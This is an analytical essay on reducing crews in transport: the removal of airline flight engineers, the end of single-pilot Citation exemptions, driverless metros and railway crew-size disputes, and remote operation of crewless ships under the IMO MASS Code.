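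## What happened when cockpit crews were cut: flight engineers and single-pilot Citations

No airline yet flies passengers with the reduced crews that EASA studied, but airlines and regulators have cut cockpit crews before. US airlines stopped using flight engineers, the third person in the cockpit, and have not brought them back. In 1984 the FAA began letting some business-jet pilots fly alone in aircraft certified for two pilots, but in September 2026 it required the second pilot again.

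### How the third person got into the cockpit

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how the flight engineer began as a travelling mechanic. In 1933 Pan American started carrying a mechanic on some aircraft to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. Two years later its flying boats had a separate station for an engineer. On later airliners the engineer sat at a panel behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel and other systems.

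After several accidents in 1947, the pilots' and engineers' unions asked for a third crew member on the larger airliners. Most manufacturers and airlines objected that the engineer's old duties had disappeared on domestic routes. In 1948 regulators required an engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. The weight limit, like the one in the locomotive firemen's agreements, was a crude substitute for measuring the crew's workload. In 1965 the FAA replaced it with workload criteria. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots later that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

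Certification set only the minimum crew, and union contracts could require more. In 1970 arbitrators ordered United Airlines to keep three people in the cockpits of its 737s throughout the next contract. They found that two should eventually be enough, but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, the arrangement lasted until 1981. In 1971 Aloha Airlines won the right to fly the 737 with a crew of two because it flew in fair weather and light traffic. Pilots at another airline, Wien, went on strike in 1977 when it tried to remove the third crew member. Wien got its two-person crews in 1979, after President Carter appointed an emergency board.

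ALPA was still fighting for a third crew member on new jets in 1981. That doesn't fit well with the account in its magazine, in which testing persuaded the union to accept two pilots on the 737.

### The evidence in 1981

The dispute peaked after the FAA certified the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA objected, and in March 1981 President Reagan appointed three people to review the decision: McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Leaf, an Air Force general. Given 120 days, they held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and had outside experts reanalyse the accident data.

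The following table gives their rates for scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. An accident counts as crew-related if investigators named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
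| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first row shows a difference that McLucas and colleagues considered statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s. The crew-related rates favor three-person crews when counted by the hour and two-person crews when counted by departure, because three-person crews flew longer flights, about 1.8 hours on average compared with 0.9. The task force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports.

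It concluded that the two records were statistically indistinguishable, so two-person crews were "at least as safe". The second claim goes further than the data. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to almost 40 percent above it. The figures are good evidence that removing the engineer didn't double the rate of these accidents, but they don't rule out a modest increase.

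The two groups also flew different aircraft. The 737 allowed a fairer comparison, since some airlines flew it with two people and others with three. The task force found no significant difference there either, but the three-person 737s made only about a tenth of all departures by twin-engine jets, which is a small sample for events this rare.

Some evidence did favour a third person. In a confidential reporting system run by NASA, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews, and they reported more trouble with distractions. In the near-collisions where three-person crews reported seeing the other aircraft in time for evasive action, the third person had spotted it first in 37 percent of cases. That is slightly more than an equal share, even though the third person had a poor view out of the window.

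McLucas and colleagues gave these findings little weight because reporting was voluntary, the analysts often had to guess the size of the crew, and the extra altitude errors came with no increase in accidents or violations of FAA rules. But accidents are so rare that a third person could catch many small errors without visibly changing the accident rate. The engineers probably did some useful checking, though equipment that warns pilots about their altitude or nearby traffic could also catch such errors.

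ALPA wanted the FAA to test every new aircraft in a simulator with both two-person and three-person crews. The task force rejected this because differences in training, experience and personality would hide the effect of crew size. A trial would need hundreds of runs to overcome that problem, as with eMCO.

### Why the task force accepted two pilots

American certification rules required only that the proposed crew be sufficient for safe operation, which was easier to establish than whether three people would be safer than two. The manufacturer was also able to compare the workload on the DC-9-80 with that on the DC-9-50, an earlier model that airlines already flew with two pilots. By 1981, jets with two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures. The safety rule was therefore much less of an obstacle than it is for a one-pilot airliner.

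The task force unanimously found that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and had been properly certified. It judged that the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development, could "potentially" be safe with two, but left the final decision to certification tests. It concluded that safety did not justify adding a third crew member to any of the four aircraft.

Its members refused to treat either side's case as a cover for money or jobs. But they noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two saw no difference. Status quo bias would produce this pattern, and under the reversal test both groups would have to justify the crew size they were used to. However, the observation came from informal conversations, and pilots who had flown only with an engineer may have been right that their own aircraft needed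 one.

### What replaced the engineer

Designers had begun removing the need for an engineer's panel long before the DC-9-80. On the first DC-9, they put every flight control within reach of either pilot and every indicator where either could see it, and they simplified the aircraft's systems. On the DC-9-80, two digital computers guided the aircraft, and either could guide it alone if the other failed. The FAA counted ten changes from the DC-9-50 that reduced the pilots' workload, nine of them by eliminating tasks. For the 757 and 767, Boeing planned to automate the operation and monitoring of aircraft systems and to show their condition on electronic displays.

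ALPA argued that some of the engineer's work would move to the two pilots, and that mental effort would replace physical effort. The tests were weak on the second point because the standard method counted observable actions and didn't measure mental workload. The manufacturer and the FAA partly made up for this by flying the DC-9-80 on realistic routes for three days at a time, with simulated failures and a simulated incapacitated pilot. The evaluation pilots unanimously judged that two pilots were enough, but they worked for the manufacturer and the regulator, not for airlines.

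Other parts of the job went to people and equipment outside the cockpit. The task force wanted cabin crews to handle passenger problems without the pilots' help, and supported a ban on unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight. Nine days before the task force reported, the FAA chose a collision-avoidance system that would warn pilots of other aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. Such a system does much of the lookout work that ALPA expected from a third crew member.

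Even after the report, the outcome was still uncertain at some airlines. Key.Aero reports that Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member on it. The 757 still became a two-pilot aircraft, as did almost every airliner designed since. Long flights carry extra pilots so that others can rest, but nobody sits at an engineer's panel. The task force had recommended relief crews for flights of more than about eight hours.

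Airline flying has become much safer since 1981. This doesn't show that smaller crews are safer, because engines, training and warning systems improved over the same period and aircraft with flight engineers gradually disappeared from passenger service. But a large increase in danger would have been hard to miss over decades of two-pilot flying. The flight engineer is one of the clearest cases of a safety-critical role that designers removed and airlines never restored.

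### One pilot in a jet certified for two

The small business jets in the Cessna Citation 500 series are nearly alike, but the FAA certified them under two sets of rules. Those certified under Part 23, which covers smaller aeroplanes, may fly with one pilot if they carry specified extra equipment. Those certified under Part 25, which covers transport aircraft, require two pilots.

The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) recounts how the agency waived the second requirement. In 1984 it gave Cessna an exemption that let one pilot fly the Part 25 jets, subject to conditions. Some commenters on the proposal worried about safety. The FAA answered that no data specifically showed that flying the Part 23 jets with one pilot was less safe than flying the Part 25 jets with two. It also expected the exemption to save operators money and to produce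 data that would help it decide whether to change the general rule.

Unlike EASA with eMCO, the FAA had in effect put the burden of proof on people who doubted the change.

The FAA later gave similar exemptions to training providers, who trained and tested pilots and then signed their logbooks. The end of the policy affected roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

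In 2024 the FAA discovered that some organisations were training pilots under exemptions that belonged to others, and it began a wider review. The review found incomplete records, flight training done in ground devices that the exemptions didn't allow, and improper tests by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. Of the 14 exemption holders operating under Part 61, the general rules for training pilots, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. Some of those 13 had only failed to answer the FAA's requests for information.

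The arrangement was also hard to supervise. An airline with an exemption remains responsible for its pilots, but a training provider has no further connection with a pilot who has left with a signed logbook. If the provider later lost its exemption, the pilot might not know.

The FAA also cited two fatal accidents, which investigators have not yet explained. In May 2025 a Citation flown by one pilot crashed near San Diego, killing six people on board. The pilot had received an improper test six months earlier. In December 2025 another Citation crashed at Statesville, North Carolina. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that all seven people on board died and that only one was qualified to command the aircraft. The second accident is weak evidence against the exemptions, because the FAA didn't say in its account whether the pilot had permission to fly alone.

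### What "twice the accident rate" measures

The FAA's main statistical argument is that over 18 years, among Citations flown by one pilot, those certified under Part 25 had about twice the accident rate of those certified under Part 23. Because every flight compared had one pilot, the figure doesn't measure how much safety a second pilot adds.

The comparison group also included two newer families, the Citation Mustang and the CitationJet. The older jets may have crashed more often because their cockpits were harder for one pilot to manage, which would be a good reason to require a second. But the cause could also be the jets' age or maintenance, their owners' experience, or the poor training the FAA had uncovered. Better enforcement might fix poor training without a second pilot.

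The rate is per aircraft, not per flight hour, so it could exaggerate or understate the danger. If the exempted jets flew twice as many hours as the others, twice as many accidents per aircraft would mean the same rate per hour. If they flew half as many hours, their hourly rate would be four times as high.

The number of accidents matters too. Chance could plausibly explain a gap between 20 accidents and 10 in two groups of equal size, but not a gap between 200 and 100. In some cases, the FAA had to assume how many pilots were on board. It describes these assumptions as conservative, but nobody outside the agency can check them without the underlying records.

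To find out what the second pilot contributes, the FAA would have to compare the same Part 25 models flown by one pilot and by two. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the accident record under the exemption was more than twice that for two-pilot flights. That comparison would be much more relevant than the one in the FAA's notice, but two-pilot flights may more often have professional crews, so part of the difference could reflect who was flying.

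The exemption was supposed to produce data, yet after 42 years the FAA justified ending it by citing a rate that doesn't account for how much the aircraft flew. This suggests that the FAA never arranged to collect the exempted jets' flight hours, the most basic information it needed to judge the experiment.

### The operators' objections

The policy took effect on 29 September 2026, four days after the FAA made it public. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) and Citation Jet Pilots, which represent operators and owners, complained that the FAA had not directly warned those affected. Citation Jet Pilots also filed freedom-of-information requests for the accident data.

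The two groups asked for a delay of at least 90 days and a joint working group with the FAA (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). They argued that the FAA could still act against anyone who broke the rules in the meantime, and that without the data nobody could tell which operators were complying. Their members save the cost of a second pilot, so the groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the request for data is still reasonable.

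The FAA's findings about training are a better argument than its accident figure. An exemption needs a safe substitute for the rule it waives, and here the substitute was training and testing. Once the FAA found that many providers had not done these properly, it could no longer assume that a pilot with a signed logbook was competent to fly alone. This justifies stopping flights by pilots with unreliable endorsements. It is a weaker reason to ground pilots who could prove they were properly trained, although the FAA would have had to find and recheck them one by one.

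In October, Bedford conceded that the FAA might have worked better with the industry. Ryan (2026), in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, reports that an NBAA official proposed combining extra training with a supplemental type certificate, which is FAA approval to modify an existing aircraft design. Bedford thought the idea deserved a closer look but insisted on "at least an equivalent level of safety". As of 22 October, the FAA had not announced a policy change or a timetable for one.

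### A new cockpit and a waiver

The airliner manufacturers redesigned the cockpit so that two people could do the work, then tested whether two were enough. The Citation exemption let one pilot fly an aircraft still certified for two, and relied largely on that pilot having better training. Equipment works the same way on every flight unless it fails, but training depends on each provider and examiner doing the job honestly.

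The outcomes may also differ because going from two people to one is harder than going from three to two, since a lone pilot has no colleague to catch mistakes or take over. But the FAA left single-pilot flying in place for the Part 23 Citations, so it doesn't regard one pilot as too few for every small jet. Approval to fly these aircraft with one pilot came with the design or with specified equipment, which supports the view that the cockpit matters, at least for private jets. Airliners carry far more people, and passengers can reasonably expect a higher standard.

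All three explanations apply to the flight engineer, in different degrees. Engineers did real work, but designers found replacements for most of it. Contracts kept a third person on some 737s for years after the FAA had certified them for a crew of two, which is strong evidence that interests can preserve a job. The safety rule delayed the change less, because two-pilot jets already had a long record.

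The first and third explanations best fit the second pilot's return to the Citation, but the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. A lone pilot in an old cockpit may lack help that training can't replace, or the FAA may have stopped believing that pilots were getting the training. The FAA could largely settle this by publishing accidents and flight hours for each Part 25 model, broken down by the number of pilots and whether a lone pilot had passed a valid test. If properly tested lone pilots had accident rates close to those of comparable two-pilot crews, the problem was supervision, while much higher rates would mean that the second pilot was doing work the exemption never replaced.

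## Trains: drivers removed, attendants and second crew members kept

No airline carries passengers without pilots, but metros in dozens of cities run trains with no staff on board. These metros make it easier to judge whether an attendant or second crew member on another railway does safety work or something else.

### Attendants on trains that could run empty

The international standard that defines the Grades of Automation is based on the assumption that anyone working on a train is needed to operate it. But RTSC, a research centre at Imperial College London that compares metros, found that some metros put an attendant on every train for reasons such as customer service, even though their lines can run unattended. RTSC calls this "Attended GoA4".

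London's Docklands Light Railway needs an attendant on every train to close the doors. An Attended GoA4 line could run trains without attendants, and if it regularly did so when they were ill, that would be good evidence that they are optional.

RTSC's finding shows that a metro can employ attendants without needing them to run its trains. It is weaker evidence that attendants do no safety work, because one person can do both customer service and safety work. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, listed the duties of attendants on a Swedish passenger train. They check tickets and run the bistro, but they also fight fires, give first aid and lead evacuations. An attendant may go years without doing any of these emergency tasks, so a survey of ordinary working days would record almost only customer service.

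### What passengers want from the person on board

Metros may also keep attendants because passengers like having them on board. Europe's Rail asked 519 European residents which level of automation they would find most acceptable, and 47 percent chose a driverless train with staff on board (GoA3). Another 36 percent chose a train that drives itself with a driver in the cab (GoA2), 10 percent chose a manually driven train (GoA1), and 7 percent chose a fully unattended train (GoA4).

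Respondents could pick only one grade, so many who preferred GoA3 might still ride a GoA4 train. The answers therefore don't support Europe's Rail's conclusion that only 7 percent accepted unattended trains. In answer to another question, 53 percent said they didn't mind whether a human or an autonomous system operated the train.

Most main-line trains in Europe still have a driver at the controls, yet that was nearly the least popular option, so simple status quo bias doesn't explain these results well. People seem to want somebody on board more than they want a driver. Earlier studies suggest this is because passengers fear being left alone during an assault or a medical emergency and don't trust help that comes over an intercom.

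The survey sample was not representative. Nearly half the respondents lived in southern Europe, and 44 percent travelled by train less than once a month or not at all. Only 37 percent had ever used an autonomous transport system, so most were judging something unfamiliar. A better study would survey the same passengers before and after their own line became unattended.

### What it takes to run with nobody on board

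The Paris metro operator, RATP, has converted two old lines to run without drivers. It automated Line 1, which opened in 1900, between 2007 and 2012, and finished converting Line 4 in early 2024. When drivers went on strike over pensions in December 2019, most of the metro closed, but Line 1 and the newer automatic Line 14 kept running because they had no drivers. Each conversion therefore weakens the drivers' power to stop the service, which gives both them and RATP a stake in automation.

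Unattended lines need some way to keep people off the track or detect them there. Stene (2018) reports in *Automation of the rail* that nearly 80 percent of stations on fully automated metro lines had platform doors. Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without them since the 1980s and instead uses sensors to detect people on the track.

A closed line also has no level crossings, and its trains don't share the track with ordinary traffic. If a train breaks down, controllers need to be able to see and speak to the passengers, and to reset the fault remotely or send another train to push it out. If that fails, passengers need a safe way to walk out, and staff have to reach them quickly. A small group of controllers and mobile staff can cover many trains because few trains fail at once.

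These lines have a good but imperfect safety record. Stene repeats a 2016 statement by UITP, a public transport association, that no automated metro line had ever had an accident with casualties. But Stene also describes an automated train in Osaka that failed to stop at the end of the line and injured a few dozen people. In June 2019, an automated train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. The operator reopened the line with drivers on board as a precaution while engineers dealt with the fault, and returned to unattended running about three months later.

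### Why the London Underground still has drivers

Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, but an operator in the cab still closes the doors and starts the train. In 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, wanted to make driverless trains a condition of emergency funding for Transport for London (TfL), partly to reduce the unions' power. The June 2021 funding agreement committed TfL to work on the idea, with the Waterloo & City and Piccadilly lines as early candidates.

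By then, TfL had estimated in a leaked assessment that converting the Underground to driverless operation would cost about £7 billion, and had judged it poor value for money. The work would require new trains, new signalling and platform doors. Some platforms curve sharply, which makes doors harder to fit, and some lines share track with main-line trains.

Evacuation is another obstacle. London's deep tunnels are barely wider than the trains and have no side walkway, so passengers have to leave through the end of the train and walk along the track. Line 1 in Paris runs in a wider tunnel close to the surface. If London needed a trained person on each train to lead evacuations, it would lose much of the saving on drivers' wages.

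TfL is not neutral, since London's mayor opposed the government's plan. Still, anyone can check the size of the tunnels, and the cost of rebuilding is a reasonable argument for keeping drivers, though it doesn't apply to new lines. The London case is therefore fairly good evidence that some old railways are too expensive to convert, but weak evidence that drivers are irreplaceable.

### Open track and level crossings

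Main-line trains run through open country, where people and animals can get onto the track. Stene reports that 964 people died in European railway accidents in 2016. Moving trains struck and killed 651 of them, and another 256 died at level crossings. Collisions and derailments killed only 55.

The most common cause of fatal collisions and derailments is a train passing a stop signal, which automatic control can largely prevent. But these accidents account for less than 6 percent of the deaths. An automatic driver would prevent few of the others, and often a human driver can't prevent them either, because a fast train can't stop within the distance the driver can see. A driver is more useful after an accident, when someone has to warn other trains and look after the injured. On a remote stretch of main line, the nearest other staff may be an hour away.

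One proposal is to have someone drive a failed train by remote control. Cogan and Milius (2023), in *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system*, tested a workstation for this. In one phase, 13 students took over a simulated train after its automation had failed and drove it for about 9 kilometres at up to 40 kilometres an hour. Feedback was positive overall, although in later tests train drivers were more cautious about the idea than signallers and students were.

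The tests are evidence that people can use such a workstation, but not that it could replace a driver. Cogan and Milius left out accidents that put passengers in immediate danger and did not examine the radio link. They propose calling in the operator only when a train needs help, because having someone watch one train continuously would be inefficient. Some jobs, such as evacuating a burning train, may still need staff on board.

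Rio Tinto's iron ore railway shows that trains on open track don't always need drivers. In 2018 the mining company began running driverless trains across the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. The trains are about 2.4 kilometres long, and controllers supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The company equipped the network's level crossings with cameras.

In May 2024 one of these trains ran into stationary wagons and derailed. Nobody was hurt, and Rio Tinto kept the system. This is strong evidence that the removal of drivers is lasting, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The trains carry no passengers, few people live near the line, and the company controls the mines, the railway and the ports. Removing drivers also saved both their wages and the expense of taking them by road to trains in the desert.

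### What happens to drivers who become supervisors

Most European main-line railways are considering a smaller step, GoA2, which keeps the driver. Europe's Rail compared Swedish drivers' current tasks with those they would have under GoA2. It expects them to make fewer decisions but to remain responsible for rare, dangerous ones. The likely risks include boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. These predictions are based on observation and earlier research, and Europe's Rail has not yet checked them against real GoA2 service in Sweden.

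In a Dutch simulation, seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers, who reschedule trains, handled the same problems with and without automated trains. When trains ran late, traffic controllers rated their workload at 3.6 out of 7 with automation and 2.8 without it. Network controllers rated theirs at 3.3 with automation and 2.2 without it. The drivers' ratings hardly changed.

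All the participants did the automated sessions second, and they said that already knowing the problems made these sessions easier. That should have lowered their workload ratings, so the real increase could be larger. But the equipment was new to them, and the planning software didn't help them spot conflicts between trains, both of which could have raised the ratings. The result is moderate evidence that automating the cab can add work in the control room, at least until the two systems are integrated. A railway that then removed its drivers would depend even more on its controllers.

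### British guards and driver-only trains

On many British trains, the dispute is about the second crew member. A guard traditionally checks that the doors are clear and tells the driver to depart. Under driver-only operation, which British Rail introduced in the early 1980s, the driver checks the doors using mirrors or camera screens, and the train can run without a guard.

In 2016 Southern, which runs commuter trains south of London, began giving its drivers control of the doors. Guards became "on-board supervisors", who looked after passengers, and a train could leave without one. The unions responded with a long series of strikes. They argued that a driver had only a few seconds to check as many as 24 camera images on a 12-carriage train, and that passengers would need a trained guard if the driver was hurt or the train had to be evacuated.

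The Office of Rail and Road reviewed Southern's plans and concluded in January 2017 that driver-only operation was safe with suitable equipment, proper procedures and competent staff. It also asked for improvements, including better camera images. The company could point to decades of driver-only service on other busy lines.

Both sides can point to accidents. At Hayes and Harlington station in 2015, the driver of a driver-only train pulled away with a passenger's hand caught in the door and dragged her along the platform. At James Street station in Liverpool in 2011, a guard gave the signal to leave while a teenager was leaning against the train. She fell beneath it and died, and a jury convicted the guard of manslaughter. Two cases can't show which arrangement fails more often, and accident rates are hard to compare because driver-only trains tend to be newer and to run on different kinds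 of line.

ASLEF, the union representing Southern's drivers, settled in November 2017, accepting a deal that included a 28.5 percent pay rise over five years. Guards no longer operated the doors, but the deal promised a second safety-trained person on every train, except in exceptional circumstances.

The exception suggests that neither side considered the second person essential on every journey. That person could still be useful, and the evidence about doors is little help in judging their value in an evacuation. The settlement is better evidence of the union's bargaining power than of what the second person adds to safety.

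### The American two-person rule

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, after railroads cut locomotive firemen and other positions. The engineer drives, and the conductor is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) set a legal minimum of two crew members per train, with exceptions. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) describes the exceptions. The largest railroads must submit a risk assessment and convince the FRA that a one-person train would be "as safe or safer" than one with two. Smaller railroads need only notify the FRA before starting one-person trains that don't carry hazardous materials. For trains that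 do, they need approval unless they had already run the service with one person for at least two years. One-person trains must also have an alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer no longer responds.

The events that led to this rule began in July 2013, when a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The engineer had parked the train for the night and left before it rolled away. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed to the accident. The FRA proposed a two-person rule in 2016 but admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less dangerous.

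In 2019, under President Trump, the FRA withdrew the proposal. It cited the same lack of statistics and said a rule would hold back automation, which could reduce human error. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimum crew sizes. A federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the FRA had not dealt with the safety concerns people had raised. Under President Biden, the FRA proposed a new rule in 2022 and adopted it in 2024.

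The FRA relied largely on the same six research reports in 2016 and 2024. The reports describe how engineers and conductors share mental work and catch each other's errors, but don't measure whether trains with two-person crews have fewer accidents. The agency changed its judgment with hardly any new evidence, saying it had given the reports too little weight in 2019.

The FRA also pointed to longer trains and to a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. But the largest railroads ran their main-line trains with at least two people, so most of that rise probably occurred on trains that already had the crew size the rule protects. The rise may justify caution about any change, but it is not evidence that one-person crews are less safe.

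The strongest evidence for a second crew member came from railway workers. A former engineer described using the horn and bell to warn a small child on the track. When that failed, the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and got the child's attention. Others described conductors who helped sick colleagues or separated a stopped train so that an ambulance could cross. The FRA also listed eight safety functions that conductors perform but Positive Train Control, the railroads' automatic braking system, doesn't.

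These accounts show that conductors sometimes do things an engineer alone could not, but not how often, or whether a worker who could reach the train quickly by truck would do as well. More than 98.5 percent of about 13,500 public comments supported the rule, but commenters are not a random sample, and unions had good reason to encourage their members to write.

The railroads had no better evidence. They argued that nobody had shown one-person crews to be less safe, but that doesn't show they are as safe. The small railroads that use them often run short trains on quiet lines, so their record would be a poor guide to the safety of a three-mile freight train. Two years without an accident would also be weak evidence, because a small railroad running 50,000 train-miles a year would have covered only 100,000. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 30 accidents per million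 train-miles.

As with the single-pilot Citations, the regulator had not collected the figures it needed. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FRA record how many people were in the controlling cab during an accident. The FRA's form recorded only how many were on the train. The FRA also lacked figures for how many miles trains ran with each size of crew, which would have made even that count useful.

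The two sides also disagreed about cost. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork. It counted no extra wages because the largest railroads already had two-person crews. But the rule would bring much safety benefit on those railroads only if they would otherwise have cut their crews, and in that case it would also cost them the wages they could have saved, so the agency can't reasonably count the accidents avoided and leave out the wages.

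In August 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule 2–1, so it remains in force. The majority held that the FRA could rely on research and first-hand accounts without waiting for accidents on one-person trains. It decided only that the agency had acted reasonably and within its powers, which is a much lower standard than showing that two-person crews are safer than one-person crews. In her dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch argued that the FRA had not properly explained why evidence it rejected in 2019 was now sufficient.

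The politics had changed by then too. BLET, the engineers' union, thanked the second Trump administration for defending the rule in court, seven years after the first had abandoned a similar one. The regulator has changed sides so often on nearly the same evidence that the evidence probably does not determine its position.

Labour agreements do more than the rule to keep the conductor on the train. Vantuono, in *FRA Crew Size Rule*, notes that they already kept one-person trains off the largest railroads. Trains' *Regulatory News Wire top stories of 2024, No. 9* reports that the Association of American Railroads complained that the rule was an "overreach" into a subject for collective bargaining. If the unions bargained the second job away, the rule would become the main obstacle to one-person trains, because a large railroad would have to prove that one person was as safe as two without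 any record of its own.

The railway evidence favours different explanations for different trains. Unattended metros and the Pilbara ore trains show that equipment and remote staff can replace a driver where the operator controls the surroundings or few people are at risk. On open passenger lines, people on board still do work that is hard to replace, especially after something goes wrong. Interests best explain why American conductors have stayed so far, and passengers' wishes may explain why some metros have kept attendants.

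A metro with attended GoA4 lines could help separate these explanations at little cost by running some trains, chosen at random, without attendants and comparing how long faults lasted, how quickly ill passengers got help and how safe people felt. In the United States, the FRA could publish accidents and train-miles by crew size, type of line and cargo. It will require annual safety data from any railroad that wins special approval for one-person trains, but those data will exist only if it approves some.

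## Ships without crews: remote operators and the captain’s place on board

Three Norwegian ships now sail without a chief engineer on board. One chief engineer oversees all three from a control centre ashore, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article by SINTEF, a research institute that helps develop such ships. It takes some arithmetic to work out how much of the job has gone, because a chief engineer still oversees the ships from shore.

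A chief engineer's post on a ship often takes two people, one aboard and one on leave, so three ships would need six. A desk ashore staffed day and night takes about five, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 35 of them. On these illustrative figures, one desk for three ships saves one job out of six, while one desk for ten ships saves 15 out of 20. If each ship had its own desk, the company would need about five engineers per ship instead of two.

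SINTEF also describes Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that inspects the seabed with nobody on board. It does the work of a much larger ship with 75 percent less crew. About a quarter of the staffing remains, on land, although some of the saving probably comes from using a smaller vessel. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Ocean Infinity, where Haagensen is an executive. Staff at one centre watch several surveillance vessels in the Middle East and step in when necessary, so control is "redistributed, not removed". The company has a commercial reason to assure customers that somebody is in charge, but its description is consistent with SINTEF's figure.

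### The work besides steering

Navigation is only one of seven functions in IMO's *Adoption of the Seafarers' Training, Certification and Watchkeeping Code*. The others are handling cargo, running the ship and caring for the people on it, marine engineering, electrical and control engineering, maintenance, and radio.

Between 2012 and 2015, the EU-funded MUNIN project worked out how a bulk carrier might cross an ocean without a crew. One crew would take the ship out of port and leave it at the start of the open-sea passage, and another would board near the destination. The table compares that plan with the IMO's current code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code.

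| Work | MUNIN's plan | MASS Code |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout | Radar, cameras and infrared sensors, with alerts to shore | Continuous monitoring of everything that safe navigation requires |
| Maintenance | More reliable or duplicate machinery, with repairs in port | Qualified people, on board or remote, who can trace faults and correct them |
| Firefighting | Detectors and fixed extinguishers | Independent ways to detect and confirm a fire, and remote control of extinguishers |
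| Mooring | A crew on board near port | Enough information and control for remote staff to do it safely |
| Rescue of others | Sensors that can spot people and alert shore | A rescue plan, and equipment that works without a crew |

Firefighting may be easier on an empty ship. The gas that smothers an engine-room fire can also kill people, so a crew has to check that everyone is out before releasing it. Software on an empty ship can release it at once. Maintenance is harder without engineers on board to clean filters, stop leaks and replace worn parts during the voyage. MUNIN's answer was to build machinery that could run for weeks without this work, which costs more and doesn't help with unexpected faults.

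Designers can't make rescue unnecessary in the same way, because the people in danger are on somebody else's ship. An owner also gains nothing commercially from being able to lift an unconscious person out of the water. If crewless ships could only report survivors, crewed ships would have to do more of the rescues.

### What the MASS Code covers

The code applies to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. It does not cover warships or cargo high-speed craft. The code works function by function, so it can apply to a fully crewed ship if software does some of the navigating.

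A ship under the code should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be, but the code doesn't specify an accident rate that would meet this standard. The flag state, the country that registers the ship, agrees on the criteria with whoever seeks approval, so two countries could reach different decisions about the same design.

Remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers, plus training in remote work. They should be able to understand what the ship's systems report, check the systems' decisions and override them. They need enough time to learn a ship's situation before taking over a watch, and the centre should give them only tasks they can do safely from land.

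Existing international rules require an officer on watch to be on the bridge or in a place directly connected with it, such as the chartroom. The MASS Code lets a flag state count a remote operations centre as such a place, even if it is hundreds of miles away, so the officer can leave the ship without a change to the rule. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of these centres to decide whether they qualify, but the adopted text leaves that decision to each flag state.

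The planned date for a mandatory code to take effect has slipped from January 2028, as reported in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022), to January 2032. According to IMO's report, several delegations called even that unrealistic and suggested 2036. In May 2026 the working group ran out of time to discuss how countries should collect experience with the voluntary code. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), by the ship certifier DNV, notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before countries finish collecting that experience. Keeping to the timetable could therefore mean writing binding rules with little evidence from ships that sail without crews.

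### Why every ship must have a master

Under the code, exactly one human master is responsible for a ship at any moment, although several may take turns during a voyage. This matters for safety because if a fire starts while a storm is approaching, somebody has to choose between conflicting aims, and everyone else needs to know whose decision to follow. The code also preserves the master's "overriding authority" to put safety ahead of the company's schedule. An employee at a screen ashore may need that protection as much as a captain at sea.

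The law provides a stronger reason than safety for keeping a ship's master. Safety requires only that a competent person has the authority, and on an unattended metro that person is a controller. But the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges each flag state to ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge of its ships, and to require masters to help people in distress. Friedman points out that the committee behind the MASS Code is a technical body concerned mainly with navigation and safety, and that the code acknowledges the need to conform to the convention. The committee therefore could not abolish the master, whatever the safety evidence.

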